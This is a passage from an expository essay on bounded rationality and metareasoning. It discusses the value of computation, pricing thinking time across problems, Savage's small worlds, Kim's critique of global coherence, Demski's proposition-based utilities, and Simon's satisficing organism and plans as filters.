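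They tested it on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the program predicted which of two outcomes would occur, gaining one point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which reduced its score. Its score was never more than 5.2% below the best possible. In the second task, it ran simulations of two to five options before choosing one, and reached 99.1% of the best possible score. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree of rewards, and reached 98.4% of the best possible score on trees small enough for the researchers to calculate that score. The table compares its average scores on the last two tasks with those of simpler policies. The planning scores are per step of the route and include the larger trees.

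| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Consider computations about one option at a time | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Treat each computation as the last | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

These are toy problems, and the learned policy did slightly worse than one competing policy at choosing an option. But thinking as much as possible was by far the worst policy in both tasks. In every task, the experimenters supplied the rewards and set the penalty for each computation in the same units. The program did not need to evaluate anything outside the task.

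Sometimes the gain from a computation and the resources it uses are already in the same units, so nobody has to convert one into the other. Tolpin and Shimony worked on programs that search for a solution satisfying many constraints, such as a timetable. Such a program can estimate how many solutions lie along each branch of its search, which helps it choose a branch, but the estimates are slow. Since search time was all that mattered, they had the program make an estimate only when it was expected to save more time than it took. On 14 benchmark problems, the program made about a tenth as many estimates as when it always made them, and search took 45% as long on average.

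The value of computation may also help to explain what animals do when they pause. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) mentions the suggestion that animals improve their behaviour by replaying memories with high computation value. Cells in a rat's hippocampus normally track where the rat is, but during a pause they often fire in sequences that trace a path elsewhere. On one theory of this replay, the value of replaying a memory is

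$$\text{value} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect on each visit to a place if the replay changes what it does there. Need is the expected number of future visits, with earlier visits counting for more. A replay that adds 2 units of reward per visit at a place the rat will visit three times is worth about 6, while one that adds 5 at a place the rat has an even chance of visiting once is worth 2.5. The theory predicts backward replay after an unexpected reward, when gain is high for the steps that led there, and forward replay before a run, when need is high for the places ahead. Recordings from rats show both patterns. The rule identifies the best memories to replay but doesn't explain how a brain could find them, since calculating the gain exactly requires knowing the replay's effect in advance.

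Need makes a thought's value depend on later occasions to use it. An agent that follows this rule must look beyond its present choice, but it only has to compare rewards within the environment it is learning about.

### Two problems with different scales

Local priorities run into difficulty when two separate problems compete for the same thinking time. In problem A, the best option so far is worth 10, and an alternative will turn out to be worth either 4 or 12, with equal chance. If the agent examines the alternative, it will end up with either 10 or 12, an average of 11, so the expected gain from examining it is 1. In problem B, the best option so far is worth 5, and the alternative is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6. Examining it raises the average outcome to 5.5, a gain of 0.5.

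Within problem A, only A's own scale matters, and it does no harm that its zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all of A's utilities by a hundred would make every gain in A a hundred times larger but wouldn't change the order of the gains. Adding a constant to the utilities would leave every gain unchanged, because the constant cancels out.

The choice between the two problems depends on how their units compare, as it did for the tax form, the friend's trouble and the puzzle. If both thoughts take the same time, the agent should think about A first when the units are equal, and about B first when a unit of B is worth more than two units of A.

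Even with one problem, an agent needs something similar to decide when to stop thinking. Tuisov distinguishes two cases. In the first, the agent has a fixed computation budget and makes the best decision it can before the budget runs out. In the second, time spent computing counts against the result. Only the second case requires measuring thinking time and decision quality on what he calls a "common utility scale". But a fixed budget for one problem usually means that someone has already decided how much time to give the others.

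The best version of the argument for a global function is that any of an agent's problems can compete with any other for the next minute of thought, so the agent seems to need exchange rates between all of them. But the argument requires only the relative sizes of the problems' units of utility. The agent does not have to compare the best outcome in A with the best outcome in B, and it needs no rate for a problem that never competes for its time.

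### A price instead of a ranking

The agent needs even less if it knows what its time is worth. Suppose that successive ten-minute slots of thought are worth 10, 6 and 3 on problem A and 8, 5 and 2 on problem B, now in the same units. The agent has four slots. A central planner would rank all six values and take the top four: 10, 8, 6 and 5. Each problem would get two slots, for a total of 29. Three slots on A and one on B would give 27, and one on A and three on B would give 25.

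The agent can reach the same split without the list by continuing on each problem only while the next slot is worth more than 4. On A it takes the slots worth 10 and 6 and stops before the one worth 3. On B it takes the slots worth 8 and 5 and stops before the one worth 2. While working on A, it doesn't need to know that B exists. Here 4 is a price of time, meaning the value an agent gives up elsewhere by spending one more unit of time on a problem. Any price from 3 up to just below 5 would produce the same split. The price of time plays the same role as Robert's price for a life, which let each hospital department decide separately what to buy.

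The two problems do not even need the same units. Suppose the agent measures B in a unit worth twice as much, so that its slots are worth 4, 2.5 and 1. The rule for B is then to continue while the next slot is worth more than 2, and the agent still spends two slots there. Each problem now has its own unit and its own threshold, and the exchange rate appears only as the ratio between the thresholds. An agent could set both thresholds by feel without ever thinking about the exchange rate, though an observer could still work it out from them.

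Prices work well when each further slot on a problem is worth less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example where this fails in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. A newspaper company has computers that plan delivery routes in three cities, and the savings depend on how long they work on each city. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third.

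No price per hour leads to the right plan for five hours, so the company has to compare whole plans. To keep the computers from working on the third city, the price must be at least two thirds of a unit per hour, because six hours there save 4 units. But at that price, five hours on the other cities would cost about 3.3 units and save only 2.5, so some of that work would not be worth doing.

Conitzer and Sandholm think such cases are common. Returns to thought usually diminish in the end, but many algorithms need a set-up phase during which nothing improves, and some start to make progress again when they switch methods. People also have problems that yield nothing for the first two hours. For these, the value set on time has to apply to whole blocks of work, and sometimes even that fails, as in the newspaper example. The agent then needs a central comparison, which covers only the problems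 competing for the time but can still be hard to compute.

### Who sets the price

In the example with four slots, trial and error can find the price. At a price of 1, demand is three slots for each problem, or six in total, which is two more than the agent has. At 2.5, demand is three slots for problem A and two for problem B, which is still one too many. At 4, demand is two slots for each, which matches the four available. Whoever adjusts the price needs to know only the demand for each problem, not the utilities behind it.

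Real problems arrive one after another, so how much an agent should value its time tonight depends partly on what will come up tomorrow. The agent cannot add up requests for time it has not yet received. It could use the usual past value of its time, but in an unusually demanding week that value would be too low, and the agent would spend too long on the problems it met first.

Trial and error also cannot determine how much weight to give one kind of value relative to another. An agent cannot learn how its friend's trouble compares in importance with a tax form by counting requests for time. The weights have to come from the agent's values or somebody else's.

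Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, build an exchange rate into their theory of limited agents. An agent starts with tendencies $Q$, the probabilities with which it would choose each option without deliberating, and thinking changes them to new probabilities $P$. It maximises

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

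The left-hand sum is expected utility. The right-hand sum measures how much information it takes to move from $Q$ to $P$, and $1/\alpha$ is the utility subtracted for each unit of information. Suppose an agent has eight options and at first would choose each with equal probability. Settling on one of them takes three bits. If each bit subtracts 0.5, settling on an option is better than choosing at random only if its utility is more than 1.5 above the average of the eight. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, $\alpha$, can represent all the limits on an agent's thinking. They treat $\alpha$ as part of the problem the agent faces, so the theory describes what to do for a given $\alpha$ but does not explain what determines it.

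### The cost of thinking about thinking

Setting a price takes thought, and so does estimating what the next slot is worth. Someone with a free hour might spend five minutes deciding which problem to open. Should she first spend a minute deciding whether those five minutes are worthwhile? Ortega and colleagues put the objection formally. An ordinary agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest utility $U(\pi)$. A metareasoner takes into account the cost $C(\pi)$ of evaluating each policy, so it maximises

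$$U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

But this is another maximisation of the same form, with $U'$ in place of $U$. Evaluating $U'$ takes resources too, which the agent ought to subtract in turn, and so on without end. Each new level is typically harder than the one below.

They conclude that no agent can take full account of its own costs of deliberation, so metareasoning cannot be a complete theory of limited rationality, though it may still be useful. In their alternative, the agent tries to maximise $U$, producing better and better answers until something interrupts it at a moment it could not predict. To an outside observer, its final choice looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and the cost of deliberation. $U - C$ represents the agent's behaviour in the sense used earlier, but the agent never calculates it.

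In practice an agent can often stop after one level with little loss. Callaway and colleagues measured this in their tornado example. The manager has 24 hours, one supercomputer, and ten or thirty cities to consider. Each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. Their program needed about one to three milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even when they allowed more than a thousand times that long for the choice, the manager lost at most one simulation, and she made better decisions than if she had divided the simulations equally among the cities.

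The example works because choosing a computation takes much less effort than doing it. When the two take similar effort, the agent has to decide how to divide its resources between them. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies that question. In either case, somebody has to judge that one level of metareasoning is enough. In the tornado example, the researchers made that judgment before the program ran.

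### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make this division of labour into a standard of rationality. They reject perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every moment, because no real machine can meet it. They also reject a weaker standard on which the agent need only find the right action eventually, since a chess program could meet it and still take $10^{50}$ times too long. Choosing the best computations for each decision leads back to the cost of metareasoning. They propose bounded optimality instead: an agent should run the best program its machine can run. In symbols,

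$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ is how well things go when it runs program $l$ in environment $E$.

The four-slot problem shows how this works. One program always gives two slots to each problem. Another uses one slot to find out what thought on each problem is worth, then divides the remaining three in the best way. On an evening with the values given above, the fixed program scores 29 and the deliberating one scores 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. Suppose that on other evenings thinking about B is worth nothing. The fixed program then scores 16, while the deliberating one puts its three remaining slots into A and scores 19. The fixed program is better overall if more than three in eight evenings are of the first kind. A designer who knows that they are can install the fixed program, and the agent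 never has to ask whether it should have deliberated.

This stops the regress inside the agent, because the comparison takes place before the agent starts. The designer still has to put in effort, but the benefit over thousands of decisions can outweigh it, so Callaway and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when an agent faces the same kind of problem many times. The reply is much weaker for a choice someone faces only once. Russell and Subramanian themselves note that if a designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation, bounded optimality is the same as choosing the best computations for that decision. The effort of finding them then benefits only that one decision.

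A bounded-optimal program may well use local priorities. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people need subgoals only because their computation is limited. With enough computing power, one can look up the shortest solution to any scrambled Rubik's cube, which never takes more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers use about 50, relying on memorised sequences and on intermediate targets such as completing one side. While working on that side, a solver ranks moves by whether they help complete it, even though a finished side is worth nothing in itself. For a human brain, this method may still be a better program than searching for the shortest solution.

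However, $V$ depends on a utility function. To call one program better than another, we need a measure of how well things go when each one runs, and that measure has to combine results from every situation the program will meet. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function belongs to whoever evaluates the agent, and the agent need not contain it. They judge an agent by what it does, whether or not it thinks at all. So under bounded optimality, the agent doesn't need to consult a common scale because the designer has already used one.

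The designer doesn't need a full global utility function either. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with an automated mail-sorting facility. Its designer can compare programs by how well they sort mail, without deciding what a letter is worth in years of life. The measure has to be as broad as the program's work, so it may be very narrow for a machine with one job but would have to cover many different kinds of tasks for a general-purpose assistant.

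A person has no designer to do this for her. Evolution and upbringing shaped her habits of thought, but a habit that helped her ancestors survive may not serve what she cares about now. She can do part of the designer's job by making rules for herself, such as answering her friends before working on research puzzles. To choose between such rules by their expected results, she has to compare, at least roughly, how much her friends and the puzzles matter to her. She can make that comparison once for many evenings, and she can ignore anything the rule will never affect.

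## The case that values need only cover the problem at hand

Someone who compares two rules for her evenings, such as putting friends first or puzzles first, leaves out nearly everything else that could happen to her. Some theorists think a rational agent never has to consider more than this. On their view, an agent's preferences should be coherent within each decision problem but need not be coherent across all of them.

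### Savage's small worlds

Savage limited his own theory in this way. In principle, it applies to one grand decision, in which a person considers every way the world might turn out and chooses a policy for the rest of her life. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical task and adds that nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He therefore recommends working with small worlds, which a person can think through in advance.

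A small world merges possible states without ruling any out. Suppose a box holds a dozen eggs, one of them brown, and each egg is either good or rotten. The box can be in 2¹² = 4,096 states. A cook who wants only the brown egg can work with two states, "good" and "rotten", each covering 2,048 states of the box.

Simplifying a problem also removes detail from its outcomes. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible at the same price, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes. A more detailed one treats owning the convertible as a gamble, because its value depends on whether he gets the long holiday in a warm region that he hopes for. He will also regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill.

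Leaving out this detail can change which option looks best. Suppose Jones gives a dry summer a probability of 0.5. The sedan is worth 5 to him in any weather, while the convertible is worth 9 in a dry summer and 6 in a wet one, or 7.5 on average. He can have one of two raffle tickets. The "dry" ticket wins the convertible if the summer is dry and the sedan if it is wet. The "wet" ticket does the reverse and comes with a bonus worth 0.5. If Jones treats the convertible as a certain 7.5, he prefers the wet ticket:

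$$\text{dry: } 0.5 \times 7.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 6.25 \qquad \text{wet: } 0.5 \times 7.5 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 = 6.75$$

If he takes the weather into account when valuing the car, he prefers the dry one:

$$\text{dry: } 0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7 \qquad \text{wet: } 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 = 6$$

The simpler calculation fails because the dry ticket delivers the convertible exactly when he would enjoy it most. Savage worked out which probability would correct the error. If $h$ and $g$ are two prizes and $P(B)$ is the real probability of an event $B$, the small world needs the probability

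$$Q(B) = P(B) \times \frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

The fraction is the expected gap in value between the prizes when $B$ happens, divided by the expected gap overall. For a dry summer, $Q$ is 0.5 × 4/2.5 = 0.8. If Jones uses 0.8 and keeps the convertible at 7.5, the tickets come out at 7 and 6, as they should. But he thinks the probability of a dry summer is 0.5, so he would lose money if he used 0.8 to price a cash bet on the weather.

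The two probabilities agree when the expected gap between the prizes is the same whether or not $B$ happens. Numbers drawn from a drum normally meet this condition, since they are unrelated to a car's value. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he could not find a usable general test. To check his small world, Jones would have to know how the value of a car varies with the details he left out. Savage left the choice of small worlds to judgment and experience.

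Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, suggests treating the result of any small model as an argument that a fuller model can defeat. In his example, he is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car worth 2 units of utility to him. There is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is 3.4 and he should rent it. When he also considers how his head of department will react, the values fall to 8 and −4, the expected utility falls to 0.8, and he should take the economy car. Further details might reverse the choice again, and he keeps enlarging the model until he has to act.

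Loui reads Savage as saying that taking more into account could never change the choice. This is true of Savage's ideal agent, whose preferences in a small world are by definition derived from the grand world. A real person starts from the small world and has no guarantee that the choice will stay the same. Loui's procedure lets that person begin without a complete set of values, though each new consideration must still be valued on the same scale as the earlier ones.

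### Preferences built for the task

Savage kept the grand decision as an ideal and set it aside for practical reasons, but Kim rejects the ideal, at least for human beings. Kim thinks experiments have undermined an assumption that decision theorists seldom state, that the preferences people use in a decision express beliefs and desires they already had. If the assumption were true, requiring coherence within each decision would automatically require it across everything a person believes and wants.

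In the study he describes, college students compared two job offers that differed only in salary and vacation days. Job A paid 31,500 dollars with 15 vacation days, and job B paid 36,500 with 5. Most students chose B. Later they saw job A again, next to a job C with 5 vacation days and no stated salary, and had to name the salary that would make the two equally attractive. Most named more than 36,500 dollars. If a student who chose B says 40,000, for example, then she values A as much as a job with 5 vacation days and a salary of 40,000 dollars, which is better than B. This implies that A is better than B, the opposite of her earlier choice.

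Kim takes the study from *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, a 1999 paper by Fischer and colleagues. They propose that the most prominent attribute, here presumably salary, gets more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Psychologists have found similar preference reversals with many kinds of options, including real bets.

A defender of global coherence can reply that the students made a mistake. Kim notes that the reversals disappear when experimenters put people through a money pump, which supports this reply. But he claims only that if people construct preferences as they need them, theorists can no longer assume that a standard for single decisions also applies to everything a person wants. They need a separate argument for coherence across decisions. Kim does not infer that the students were right.

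### A demand that nobody can meet

Kim then argues that no such argument can succeed for human beings if the coherence has to cover everything:

1. Global coherence requires one set of preferences that a person could use in any decision.
2. Any outcome could turn up in some decision. Somebody might offer a donkey wearing a blue hat as a lottery prize, for example.
3. So her preferences must take account of every possible state and consequence, described completely. A complete state answers every question she could ask about the world, down to the location of each particle.
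4. Nobody can grasp such a description, so nobody can have preferences that depend on one.
5. A requirement of coherence applies only to judgments that a person is able to make. Global coherence therefore does not apply to human beings.

Kim compares this to asking someone to rank dog alarms by how startling they would seem, when all of them are too high-pitched for humans to hear. Insisting that the ranking be transitive would be silly, because the person has no judgments to put in order.

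One objection is that an agent could evaluate a complete state one piece at a time. Kim replies that values interact, so evaluations of the pieces may not combine simply. Someone who has ranked jobs by salary and then by location still does not know how to rank them by both. Loui, for example, adds up the contributions of separate properties unless he knows of an exception. If smoking contributes −20 and having cancer −50, the sum would be −70, but he might judge the two together to be only −60. Each exception needs a judgment about the combination, and the number of combinations doubles with every new property.

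Kim's third step is too strong for the trader who cares only about final wealth, because the trader's rule ignores where the particles are. Kim's argument is stronger against people whose many concerns interact.

Kim thinks that even a requirement to consider only what is relevant would be too demanding, if "relevant" covers everything that could reasonably change a person's mind. Her plan for the weekend affects her family, her work and everyone she might meet, and those effects have further effects. She concludes that she must be free to decide which of her concerns count in the present decision and to neglect the rest.

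### Goals, and degrees of rationality

On Kim's account, people have some stable values, such as health, wealth and leisure. Each value on its own implies only that more of something is better if all else is equal. The goal a person adopts for a decision determines which values count and how to trade them off. Kim imagines running a marathon without enough training. His goal is to finish unless doing so would cause lasting damage. This goal makes only success and health relevant and settles the conflicts between them. It ranks finishing in temporary pain above dropping out in good health, and dropping out in good health above finishing with a permanent injury. With a different goal, such as finishing no matter the damage to his health, he could rank the same outcomes differently.

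So far this seems to permit almost anything. Suppose Steve can take either of two bets with the same expected winnings, but one comes with a flogging. If his only goal in this decision is to make money, he can coherently be indifferent between them. Kim replies that choosing a goal is a decision too, and that Steve made it badly because he also cares about pain and could easily have taken it into account. Kim calls people like Steve myopic, and calls people unintelligible if their preferences within a single decision form a loop.

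The students who reversed their preferences may have had different goals for the two tasks. For example, a student might aim to save money when choosing a job and to travel when naming a salary. She would be coherent within each task, and each goal might be reasonable, but she would lack a coherent strategy for evaluating jobs. Kim calls such people flip-floppers. He regards them as irrational in some sense but leaves open whether demanding consistency across decisions is reasonable. He suspects that depends on how the decisions are related.

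For Kim, rationality therefore comes in degrees, like competence. People can be more or less coherent, over a wider or narrower range of problems. This fits the limits of human thought better than a single standard that everyone fails, but it does not remove the need for trade-offs. To decide that avoiding a flogging matters, Steve has to appeal to values outside his goal of making money. That case is easy because he gives up nothing by pursuing the broader goal. In Kim's harder case, one bet might bring untold wealth and the other lasting euphoria. Steve cannot choose between these goals without some view of how much wealth matters compared with euphoria. The person with one free hour is in the same position when she chooses which problem to take up.

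### Values without complete worlds

One response to the objection that nobody can grasp a complete world is to attach values to something smaller. Demski (2020) does this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* without giving up expected utility theory. He rejects the assumption that a rational agent's utility function assigns numbers to complete physical configurations of the universe, and that the agent works out the value of everything else from those numbers. He prefers the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "I get a job in Cardiff".

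The values have to fit together in a certain way. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by probability:

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose a woman thinks she has a 0.1 chance of getting a well-paid job in Cardiff, which she values at 10, and a 0.2 chance of getting a badly paid one there, which she values at 4. Then a job in Cardiff is worth (0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 4)/0.3 = 6 to her. She could also start by valuing a job in Cardiff at 6 and think about the pay later, as long as the values she then gives the two kinds of job average 6 when weighted by their probabilities. She can go on dividing propositions in this way without ever reaching one that describes the whole world.

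Demski illustrates the advantage with a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. To calculate the utility of a complete history, a program would look for the day of the press, and would search forever if there was none. But an agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will press the button eventually. If this starts at one half, with chances of 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on, the expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate these values easily, and they give it a good reason to press the button at once.

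A reviewer objects beneath the post that the sums are not always easy. If someone picks a computer program at random and will press the button when the program stops running, no method can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed, so valuing propositions does not help. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer cannot evaluate. Demski later explained that he had combined separate points, and that the case for attaching values to propositions does not depend on the one about computation.

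His approach partly answers Kim, because the agent only has to value things it can think about. Demski removes the complete worlds, but the values are still global in an important sense, because they all lie on one scale and the averaging rule requires them to be coherent across every decision the agent faces. In the standard version of the theory, any proposition can be divided further, so the agent ranks infinitely many of them. Even then, according to Steele and Stefánsson's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2020), its preferences do not determine a single probability function.

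He would relax that demand by using logical induction, a method for revising probabilities when an agent has not had time to work out all the implications of its beliefs. The agent could then update its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit. A comment on the LessWrong post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points to work by the philosopher Richard Bradley on agents with incomplete attitudes, in a framework much like Jeffrey and Bolker's. That work may offer another way to relax the demand, by letting an agent value some propositions and leave others unranked.

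### Can an unreachable ideal guide anyone?

Defenders of global coherence can admit that nobody achieves it and still treat it as an ideal, like perfect play in chess. A person could move towards it by correcting inconsistencies as she finds them. For example, Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage revised his answers to Allais's puzzle when he learned that they were inconsistent.

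Kim asks why becoming more coherent should make someone more rational if the ideal of full coherence does not apply to her. This is not a strong reply, because a step toward an ideal can be worth taking even if the ideal is unreachable. The professor whose preferences formed a loop would save 60 dollars by removing it, however incoherent the rest of her preferences were. But that benefit comes from avoiding a particular loss, not from being closer to the ideal. If an inconsistency causes no loss, the defender needs some other reason for removing it.

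Binmore adds that consistency is only one virtue among others. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, yet physicists keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. They hope for a single theory that would remove the conflict, but they would be foolish to abandon either one today. He also thinks that Savage's method of checking and revising works only in a small world, where a person can examine in advance everything she might learn. In a large world she will meet events she never considered, and it may then be rational to change her mind in ways her earlier plans did not allow for.

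Kim's argument does not count against Jeffrey's weaker condition, that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase), because a person can meet it without grasping a complete state. The students' answers about the job offers fail this condition, since no single ranking puts A above B and B above A. To defend those answers, Kim would have to say that preferring a job when choosing and preferring it when naming a salary are different attitudes, which need not agree.

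Extendibility is a condition on all of a person's preferences together, but a weak one. Someone who has never compared holidays with careers can satisfy it, because many different rates of exchange between the two would complete her ranking. She doesn't have to choose a rate until she faces a decision that involves both.

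## The case for standards and plans instead of a common scale

Even a decision that involves both holidays and careers may not require a rate of exchange between them. Someone could decide that she needs five weeks off a year and enough pay to cover her rent, and take the first job that offers both. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, defended this method in the 1950s. If she already has a job, she could plan her holidays around it. Philosophers and computer scientists later developed a theory of this kind of planning.

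### An organism that looks for food

Simon's 1956 paper "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" describes an imaginary organism that has to find food to survive. Simon concluded that there was no need to postulate a "utility function" for it, or any way of calculating how much of one want it would give up for another. His memoir, *Models of My Life*, describes the model as a workable design for a creature of bounded rationality that could satisfy many needs without superhuman intelligence.

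In the simplest version, the organism needs only food. It lives in a maze of branching paths where most points are empty and a few hold a meal. It can see a few moves ahead and store a limited amount of energy. When hungry, it wanders at random until it sees a meal, then goes straight there and eats. When it isn't hungry, it can rest.

Its chance of survival depends on four numbers:

- $p$ is the proportion of points that hold food.
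- $d$ is the number of paths leading on from each point.
- $v$ is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- $H$ is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings $d^v$ new points into view, and the chance that none of them holds food is $(1-p)^{d^v}$. To reach a meal in time, the organism must see one within $H-v$ moves. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

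$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}$$

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead on from each point, the organism sees three moves ahead, and $H-v$ is 100. The organism sees a thousand new points with each move, and the chance that at least one has food is 9.5%. The chance of seeing no food in a hundred moves is about one in 22,000. (Simon's own figure was one in 10,000.) If the organism could last a third longer, so that $H-v$ was 133, the chance would fall to about one in 600,000. If it instead saw four moves ahead, with $H-v$ still 100, the chance would fall to about one in 10⁴³. In a small computer model, *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, vision and fairly direct movement are also important when resources are rare.

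The organism never compares two meals or two paths. It has no reason to, because food is scattered at random, so all unexplored paths are equally promising, and extra food is useless once its store is full. If meals differed in quality, or if some paths smelled of food, an organism that compared them could do better.

The example also shows a danger in setting standards locally. A one in 22,000 chance of starving seems negligible for a single meal. But an organism that took the same chance twice a day for ten years would have about a 28% chance of starving at some point. Whether the risk is low enough depends on how often the organism will take it, and the organism can't learn that from one search.

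### Several needs and a limited day

Simon's organism can meet several needs one at a time. It looks for water when its water runs low and for food when its food runs low, and it starts each search early enough to finish before the supply runs out. This requires a threshold for each need, but the organism never has to judge how much water a given amount of food is worth.

The memoir includes a short story that Simon based on the model. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of countless windowless rooms, a few of which contain a table with a meal. He can look through several glass doors at once, but he can't go back through a door once it has shut behind him. In a typical day he sleeps for eight to ten hours, searches for food for three and eats for two. He spends the other ten or so wandering, looking at murals and daydreaming.

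Hugo can live without trade-off rates because he has these ten hours. If he also needed four hours a day to find books, he could search for them after dinner and still have time left. But three such needs would take twelve hours, more than he has. He could not meet them all, however he alternated between them, and his thresholds would not determine which one to neglect.

He could rank his needs in a fixed order, with food always before books. This works in an emergency, but on an ordinary day he would have to give up any number of books for a slightly safer supply of food. If all his needs were for survival, he could divide his time to give himself the best chance of staying alive, and that chance would be his common scale. But it would not help him choose between books and company, because he can live without either.

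Hugo's trouble begins when he acquires tastes. He walks past a table with rye bread because he would prefer white, and later he develops a liking for ripe olives. His searches take longer, although at first they only use up idle time. Insisting on white bread would lower $p$ in Simon's formula. If half the tables in Simon's example had white bread, the chance of starving before finding a suitable meal would rise from one in 22,000 to about one in 150. Hugo avoids this at first by not insisting on his favourites at every meal.

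### Standards that move

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published a year before the paper on the organism, attacked economists' picture of a rational person as someone with stable, well-organised preferences who can calculate which option ranks highest. His alternative was satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a standard he called the chooser's aspiration level. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* applies this idea to the hungry organism, which explores while its energy is below that level and rests once it is above it.

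A satisficer can have several standards at once. Someone looking for a flat might require a rent below 900 dollars and at least four hours of daylight, without knowing how many dollars an hour of daylight is worth to her. She will reject a flat that rents for 905 dollars and has light all day, which she might regret. And if two flats both pass, and one is cheaper and brighter, she could choose the worse one and still meet her standards. To avoid this dominated choice, she needs at least a rule against taking an option that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none.

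Simon proposed that an agent's standards change with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. One of his examples was a person selling a house, who sets a price each day and accepts an offer only if it meets that price.

Suppose she gets one offer a week, equally likely to be 180, 190, 200, 210 or 220 thousand dollars, and each week of waiting costs her 3 thousand. If she knows all this, her best plan is to hold out for at least 210, which brings in 210.5 on average after the cost of waiting. Accepting the first offer brings in 200 on average. If she knows nothing about the offers, she could start by holding out for 220 and lower her standard by 10 each week. This brings in about 207.9 on average, so she gets most of the best plan's gain over accepting the first offer without knowing any probabilities.

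Suppose the market has fallen and every offer is 40 thousand lower. A seller who still holds out for 210 thousand never sells. The seller with the falling standard waits four weeks longer than before and gets about 155.9 thousand, when she could have got 170.5 thousand if she had known the new offers. Her method is safer than a fixed standard in an unfamiliar market, but how well it works depends on where she starts and how fast she comes down. She still has to take some account of what waiting costs, because at 15 thousand a week she should come down much faster.

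Sometimes the environment makes a simple method just as good as maximising. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (2018) includes a formal model in which a sufficiently rich environment lets an agent achieve a complex goal with a simpler procedure. For example, if a website hides flats with less than four hours of light and lists the rest from lowest rent to highest, a person who takes the first one gets the cheapest flat that is bright enough. She makes the same choice as a careful maximiser with the same aims, without comparing any flats herself.

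### Satisficing for the sake of something else

The philosopher David Schmidtz asked why anyone would satisfice, or be content with an option that is merely good enough. He distinguished a person's local goals, such as getting a good price for her house, from her wider aim of making her life go well. She may accept $210,000, although a better offer could still come, because she wants to spend her time on other things. By satisficing about the house, she may be doing the best she can for her life as a whole.

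This explanation makes satisficing sensible, but also limits when it is. If the seller has two firm offers, one for 210 and one for 220, that are otherwise identical, she saves no time by taking the lower one. She could have another reason to take it, such as liking the buyers, but then she cares about more than the price. The lower offer meets her standard, but that doesn't justify choosing it over the higher one.

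A defender of a global utility function could object that Schmidtz's account still requires one, because a person can judge how much is enough only by considering her wider aims. A standard for the house that takes proper account of her other projects has much the same effect as putting a value on her time. Yet she may only need to notice that three months of viewings have left her no evenings for anything else. She can then lower her standard without deciding what an evening is worth, and raise it again if she finds herself with nothing to do.

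This kind of adjustment is crude and works best when the same choice comes up repeatedly, but most people sell few houses. Someone who has set her standard too low may find out only after the sale.

### Plans as filters

An agent can use standards to decide when to stop looking at options, but not to decide which options to look at. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design in which an agent with limited resources uses its existing plans to make that second decision. A major role of plans in this design is to reduce how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

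Suppose a woman in London intends to attend a conference in Leeds on Friday. Her intention does three things:

1. It poses a problem. She has to get to Leeds, so she starts to compare trains and buses. She would have had no reason to think about either without the plan.
2. It rules options out. If a colleague invites her to dinner in London on Friday evening, she can refuse as soon as she sees that the two don't fit together. She doesn't ask how good the dinner would be.
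3. It can give way. If her father goes into hospital on Thursday, she reconsiders the trip even though visiting him is incompatible with it.

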